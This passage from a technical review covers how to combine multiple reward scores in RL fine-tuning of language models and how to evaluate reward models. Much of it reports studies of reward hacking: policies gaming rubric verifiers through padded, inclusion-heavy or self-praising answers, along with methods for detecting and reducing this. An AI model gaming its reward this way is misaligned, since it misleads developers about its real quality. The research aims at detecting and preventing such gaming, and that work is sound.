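Wang and colleagues conclude that the product gives the most faithful account. Part of its lead in the first column comes from how it is calculated, because an expert that contributes a lot to the total will usually agree with the total. Removing an expert tests influence more directly, and on that test gating weights did slightly better than the product. Recording each component's weight times its score gap is still useful when investigating a reward, because the weight alone doesn't show which answer the component scored higher.

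### Holding one score above a floor

A weighted sum always allows some gain in helpfulness to pay for a loss of safety. A constraint lets the developer set a minimum instead, for example by maximizing helpfulness while average safety stays at 0.90 or above. Training then uses the reward

helpfulness + λ × safety

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. In its simplest form, the update after each batch is

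λ ← max(0, λ + η × (0.90 − average safety))

where η is a step size. If λ is 1, η is 2 and the batch averages 0.80, λ rises to 1.2 and safety counts for more in the next batch. If that batch averages 0.95, λ falls to 1.1.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the language model to maximize helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. The limit requires a harm score with a fixed zero, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide, so they also trained the harm model on labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless.

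With a minimum safety score as a constraint, the developer no longer has to guess how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. But the constraint applies only to the average, so nine answers with a safety score of 1 and one with a score of 0 meet a minimum of 0.90. A behaviour that must never occur therefore needs a veto applied to each answer.

### Normalizing before or after adding

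GRPO usually combines several scores by adding them and then normalizing the totals within the group. Suppose a group has two answers, each judged on two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalize to −1 and +1. If the better answer meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, which also normalize to −1 and +1, so meeting the second criterion doesn't raise its normalized score.

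*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each score within the group before adding the scores together. The first case still gives −1 and +1, but the second gives −2 and +2. (The paper reports 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch, which keeps the signal in the second case twice as strong as in the first.

The problem is smaller in larger groups with a mix of results. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 normalize to −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so an answer that meets both criteria earns more than one that meets only one. Liu and colleagues also claim that their method produces a signal when three answers have equal totals, with scores of 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights it doesn't, because each answer's two normalized scores add up to zero.

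In the experiments, normalizing first generally worked better. Averaged over five runs on tool use, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. On mathematics with a length limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition with this method and 23.1% with ordinary GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so the method mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while making answers much shorter. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead did not work, because the tool-use policy never learned the required format.

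Other researchers have found smaller or less regular gains. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models with seven rewards and averaged their accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model size | Add first, GRPO (%) | Normalize first, GDPO (%) | CorrGRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
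| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO adds the scores first but divides by a number based on the correlations between them, so a score with a wide range can't dominate that number. Hu and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to tune GDPO. Still, normalizing first made almost no difference below 7 billion parameters. *Two is better than one* (2026), however, found that normalizing first worked better for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two rewards, most clearly on school mathematics. When the rewards were added first, the one that varied more dominated.

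Normalizing first also changes what the weights mean. The gap between meeting and missing a criterion becomes 3.0 if one of eight answers meets it, but 2.0 if four do. Rare successes therefore count for more, which may help with difficult criteria. But normalizing also turns two scores of 0.90 and 0.91 into −1 and +1, even if the difference is only noise from the judge. The same problem made equalized gains rank answers worse.

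*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) leaves out a criterion for any group in which the standard deviation of its scores is 5% of their possible range or less. To be included, a criterion must also have at least six valid scores in the group and a reliability of 0.8. The method clips normalized scores at −5 and +5.

### When easy criteria pay for hard ones

One criterion can be easier to satisfy than another even when their scores are on the same scale. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the policy learned within about 100 training steps to keep answers short, and its accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit.

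Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect.

The same problem can do more damage with rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Advice to stay hydrated can add as much reward as a correct decision to send someone to hospital, and it is much easier to write.

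The proposed remedy gives credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria that the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In a sum with equal weights, raising any of these probabilities by the same amount adds equally to the expected reward. With all-or-nothing credit, the expected reward rises by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit increase in the hard criterion's probability, but by only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per unit for an easy one. However, only 16% of answers earn the credit, so about a quarter of GRPO groups of eight answers would contain no success and give no signal from these criteria.

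Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss on the physician-written criteria. Having the judge rate the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, in line with the earlier finding that whole-list ratings worked best for rubrics. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physician-written criteria and 35.0 on the prompt-specific ones, a clear improvement over the weighted sum, but the untrained model still did far better on the physician-written criteria. A language model, not clinicians, scored all the answers.

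### Normalizing, grouping and vetoing together

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combine several of these ideas for questions about images. A program checks criteria with definite answers, a judge scores the rest, and the method then builds the reward in four steps:

1. It stretches each criterion's scores within the group. If all the scores are above a threshold, they spread over the range from 0.5 to 1. If all are below it, they spread from 0 to 0.5. A mixed group uses the full range from 0 to 1.
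2. It adds the stretched scores with fixed weights.
3. It sets the total to zero if any essential criterion is below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are between 0.5 and 1. Additional criteria can't make up for this. Repetition loops and mixed languages also set the total to zero.
4. GRPO normalizes the totals as usual.

With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This makes small differences visible, but the third step applies the veto to the stretched scores, which has odd effects. If three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the only essential criterion, the middle score drops to 0.4 and that answer gets a total of zero. If they score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the best score rises to 0.5, so that answer isn't vetoed. Applying the veto to the original scores would avoid both results. The last step normalizes the totals, which brings back the two-answer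 problem.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of three datasets. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first dataset, 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks.

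The ablations test only the grader. On answers written to fool it, the grader gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time by default, 21.2% without the checking programs and 22.4% when it could see the correct answers. Its accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed. No experiment removes the stretching or the vetoes, so it is unclear whether the way the method combines scores contributed to the benchmark gains.

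### Users who want different things

Even a technically sound weighting favours some users over others. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for completeness, and another has these scores reversed. If the two weights add up to 1, the short answer gets the higher reward whenever brevity's weight is above 0.5. No fixed weight suits both a user who wants a quick reply and one who wants every detail. Learning from preferences has the same problem. If 60% of raters prefer the short answer, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when that answer scores 0.41 higher, and the policy learns to favour it for everyone. A gating network can't help when both users send the same prompt, unless it receives information about the user.

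An ordinary comparison hides this conflict as well. If one answer is 2 points better on one aspect and 2 points worse on another, the total gap is zero, just as it is for two identical answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, separate the two cases by letting the rater choose among four labels: first better, second better, equally good, or incomparable. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each label a strength:

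- First better: half the sum of the aspect gaps
- Second better: minus half that sum
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of the aspect gaps) + β

Here d is the number of aspects, and α, β and γ describe how readily the rater uses the last two labels. A softmax turns the strengths into probabilities. With two aspects, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the probabilities are:

| Gaps on the two aspects | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
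|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| +2, −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |

The model therefore learns from pairs that developers usually discard. For example, some of the near-ties removed from HelpSteer2-Preference may have been conflicts between aspects. But the model still adds up the aspects to predict which answer a rater will choose, and given that the rater picks one, the probability is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the summed gap.

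Training is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aspects, no model that treats all four labels sensibly has a loss that is convex in the aspect gaps for every label. Convexity would rule out poor local minima in those gaps. The developer must also know the number of aspects in advance. The theory describes one rater with conflicting aims, so it doesn't cover how to combine ratings from people who disagree.

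Keeping the aspects separate produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, where none can improve on one aspect without losing on another. The developer still has to pick one policy or let each user choose.

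## Testing the reward model and detecting reward hacking

A developer can catch some faults in a reward before training a policy and others only during training. The developer can tell whether a fine-grained reward was worth building instead of a holistic one only by comparing the finished policies.

### Agreement with people before training

The first test measures how well the reward model's scores agree with human marks. The developer holds out whole prompts, because two answers to the same prompt share facts and wording. The test set also includes answers from at least one policy that contributed nothing to the training data. Two people mark every answer independently. For each aspect and segment type, the developer then compares the model's agreement with a person to the two people's agreement with each other.

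Raw accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model. The facts model in the 2023 question-answering study was correct about 78% of the time, but this closes only about 40% of the gap between the accuracy of always answering "no error" and the workers' rate of agreement with each other. When errors are rare, it also helps to report the share of marked errors the model catches and the share of its flags that are correct.

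A reward model can rank whole answers correctly even when its scores for individual segments are wrong. To test the segment scores, a developer can change one fact in a correct answer and see which scores change. If "Michael Collins stayed in orbit" becomes "Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit", that sentence's factuality score should fall and the other scores should barely change. With 200 such edits, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

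### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Public benchmarks let developers compare their reward model with others. Most questions in RewardBench 2 require a reward model to score one good answer above three worse ones, so random guessing gets 25% of these right.

A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't reliably produce a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO results for six reward models built from the same family of models as the policy and trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests, with the highest-scoring reward model's policy at 59.8. Reward models from other families, or trained on dissimilar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but did worse in PPO. The benchmark therefore better predicts how well a reward model will choose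 among finished answers than how well it will train a policy. Similarly, in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 results, the reward model with the lower RM-Bench score produced the better policy.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy produce better policies. They made ten reward models by training each of two Llama models on five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and used each reward model to train the same policy with PPO. The correlation between the policies' win rates and the reward models' accuracy was 0.34 for RewardBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.89 for MRMBench, the researchers' own benchmark.

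With ten models, the 95% intervals for these correlations are roughly −0.37 to 0.80, 0.30 to 0.95 and 0.59 to 0.97, so it is uncertain which benchmark best predicts the win rate. The reward models differed only in their base model and amount of data. Any measure that improves with more data would correlate with the win rate here, but might not help a developer choose between a holistic and a fine-grained reward.

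### Probing which dimensions a reward model represents

MRMBench covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Huo and colleagues test each dimension by probing. They freeze the reward model, take the vector h that represents an answer at its last token, and train one linear layer, W, to predict a human label such as "correct" or "incorrect", with probabilities given by softmax(hW). Each probe trains on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers, which takes about 40 minutes on two GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

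Huo and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6% on the easy version, which has two labels per dimension. But a probe could probably average about 74% by giving every answer the most common label, without learning anything from the reward model. This is the most likely reason that two unrelated reward models, RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM-13B, have almost the same six accuracies, apparently listed in a different order, and that several others also score exactly 90.9% on complexity. A developer should report the share of the most common label beside each result, and run the same probe on the base model to see what preference training added.

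A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about a dimension, but the reward may not depend on that information. Editing one quality of an answer and measuring the change in score tests more directly what the reward depends on.

Huo and colleagues also used the vectors to decide when to trust a reward. They computed an average vector for each label and, during PPO, discarded any answer whose vector was too far from all the averages. In one training run, the policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The distance probably measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which would explain the gain, since reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar answers.

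### What to track during training

During training, the developer should regularly grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts and plot the reward, each aspect's score, the average answer length and an outside measure that the policy isn't trained on. The aspects need separate curves because a gain in one can hide a fall in another. A judge from a different model family can supply the outside measure, and human ratings at a few checkpoints can test the judge.

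The direction of the curves matters more than the distance between them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) points out that a constant bias in an outside judge shifts its whole curve up or down but can't make it fall while the reward rises. A bias that changes with the answers could make the curve fall. For example, if the outside judge dislikes long answers more than people do, its scores will fall as answers grow, even if readers are satisfied.

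### Verifier errors in rubric training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes of hacking. The judge that checks criteria, which the paper calls the verifier, may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. The rubric may also omit something important, which allows hacking even when the verifier applies the rubric correctly.

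They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the policies' answers.

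The researchers defined an exploitation rate over the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first is the only one that all three judges reject, the rate is 50%.

| Training verifier | Field | Agreement with panel before training (%) | Exploitation rate (%) |
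|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19–28, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

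The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy exploits nothing new. If the verifier's random errors add 5 false credits at every checkpoint, the rate is 38% (5 of 13) when there are 8 real improvements, but 63% (5 of 8) when progress slows to 3. The reward curves are therefore better evidence of hacking. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Both policies finished well above the starting model on HealthBench, so hacking and real improvement occurred together.

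The panel is also an imperfect standard. On about 3,200 criteria graded by medical experts, its members had F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier, had 80.2. Some of the exploitation measured under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be panel error. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, so the evidence that it was exploited is firmer.

A language model sorted 53,447 false credits into three types:

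- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements.
- In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported.
- In 29%, the answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea but didn't make the required claim.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were similar. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first type whichever verifier a developer uses.

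Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap should approach zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

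### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier didn't solve the second problem. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, panel judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
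|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required correctness or forbade something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

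On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and its answers lengthened less. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and things to avoid, but the policy was not trained on these rubrics, so the smaller decline doesn't show that better-balanced rubrics would prevent the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest a controlled experiment that varies the balance of criteria.

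In a separate comparison of all four runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science.

Judges working without the rubric, however, had to score conciseness and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the starting model's style. No person compared the answers, and each configuration had only one training run.

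### Injecting known biases

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which bias the policy will exploit or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they choose the bias. The reward is

clean rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases wishing the reader well and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. Six of the eight runs produced hacking.

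They tracked two smoothed signals, the gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both signals crossed their thresholds, using the most common result from 12 pairs of thresholds. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier for features that appeared more often in successful answers early in training. When asked, Qwen3-4B could produce the fixed layout only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features, and it exploited the layout more slowly.

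General benchmarks can miss this kind of hacking. When an injected bias rewarded self-praise, the policy trained on instruction following scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than the 8.5 scored by a policy trained without the bias. On IFBench, it scored only 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy without the bias.

RHDA is an agent that reads logs of prompts, answers, rubrics and rewards without seeing the clean score. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is and narrows down when it began. Over the six runs, its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run with the fixed layout. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 198 steps. Monitors that judged sampled steps separately missed hacking in three runs.

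The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The injected shortcuts are also simple enough to identify by matching text patterns, whereas real judges have several biases at once. Wang and colleagues leave combined biases for later work.

### Rubric Dropout and early stopping

Yang and colleagues try to make a rubric harder to exploit with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to that prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

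Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.2 on each of five. If dropout removes each criterion with probability 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22. An advantage that depends on one criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition for why dropout might help, but the average incentive to exploit that single criterion remains, at least before GRPO's rescaling.

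They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade answers to HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, a set of research questions. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400–600 and the highest score without dropout at any checkpoint.

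| Model size and field | No dropout (%) | 30% dropout (%) | 50% dropout (%) | Peak without dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

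In the 8-billion-parameter runs, 50% dropout reduced the average gap between the two judges from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. The method requires no extra judge calls. The reward on training prompts changed by less than a point, though that figure also came from GPT-4o-mini. Removing 60% of criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout.

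Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the later average with dropout, by about 10 points for the largest science policy. Noise somewhat inflates a peak chosen from about 30 evaluations, but it can't explain a difference that large. A developer who can use an outside judge at regular checkpoints would therefore do better to save the best checkpoint, with or without dropout.

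The smaller gains are also uncertain. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The first run beat training without dropout by 3 points, while the second did not beat it. The 3.1-point difference between the runs is larger than every gain in medicine, but well below the 8-billion-parameter science gains of 6 to 7 points.

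A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If two near-duplicates each have an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear 25% of the time, but if they form one block, both disappear 50% of the time. The reported gains over ordinary dropout are 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the second pair of runs in the repeated setting. In the first pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

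### A matched comparison with a holistic reward

To find out whether a fine-grained reward is better than a holistic one, a developer needs at least three policies:

1. One trained on a holistic reward learned from preferences.
2. One trained on the fine-grained scores, with their weighted sum given at the last token.
3. One trained on the same scores and weights, with each score given at the end of its segment.

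Comparing the first two policies measures the benefit of the richer labels and separate aspects, while comparing the last two measures the benefit of placing the rewards earlier.

The reward models should start from the same base model and learn from the same prompts and answers. Annotators should spend as many hours on preferences as on detailed marks, counting time for training and quality checks. Each method gets the same number of settings to try, and the developer chooses among them using development prompts and a measure that is independent of the reward models. Choosing by each method's own reward would favour whichever reward is easiest to exploit.

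Fine-grained rewards often need more model calls, so the holistic method should get the same total compute, perhaps through a larger reward model or more sampled answers. The developer should also compare the policies at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The 2023 toxicity experiment did not guarantee this.

People who did none of the labelling should judge the final answers, in random order and without knowing which policy produced them. They should give an overall preference before seeing the list of aspects, because the list could steer their choice towards the qualities that the fine-grained reward targets.

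Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons that don't end in a tie. If 45% are ties, as in the 2023 question-answering study, that means about 1,400 in total. Spreading the comparisons over several training seeds requires more training, but it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of ratings. If the true win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, 780 decided comparisons give a standard error of about 3.5 points when they all come from one pair and 2.2 points when they are spread over five.

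### Symptoms, causes and checks

When a curve looks wrong, changing one part of the grading at a time is the quickest way to narrow down the cause. If a stronger judge with the same rubric rejects the new credits, the training judge is the likely cause. If it accepts them but people rating without the rubric prefer earlier answers, the cause is more likely the rubric or the weights.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next checks |
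|---|---|---|
| Answers get longer without better outside ratings | Adding up segment scores rewards extra segments; raters or the judge favour length; the rubric mostly rewards inclusion | Score an answer and a padded copy; compare total and average segment rewards; add up the weight on errors and things to avoid |
| One aspect rises as another falls | Unequal score scales; an easy criterion pays for a hard one; the aspects really conflict | Compare each score's spread; record weight × score gap; change one weight and retrain; ask raters whether the trade is worthwhile |
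| Reward rises while outside ratings fall | The judge gives false credit; the rubric has gaps; answers have moved beyond the reward model's training data; the outside judge has its own bias | Regrade with a stronger judge and the same rubric; have people rate without the rubric; measure accuracy on recent answers; return to the best earlier checkpoint |
| One phrase or layout spreads through high-scoring answers | The judge rewards a surface feature | Remove the feature and rescore; find when it first became common |
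| The reward model does well on benchmarks but its policy is poor | The benchmark's answers differ from the policy's; the reward's scale or placement disrupts training | Have people label pairs from the current policy; give the same total reward at the last token |
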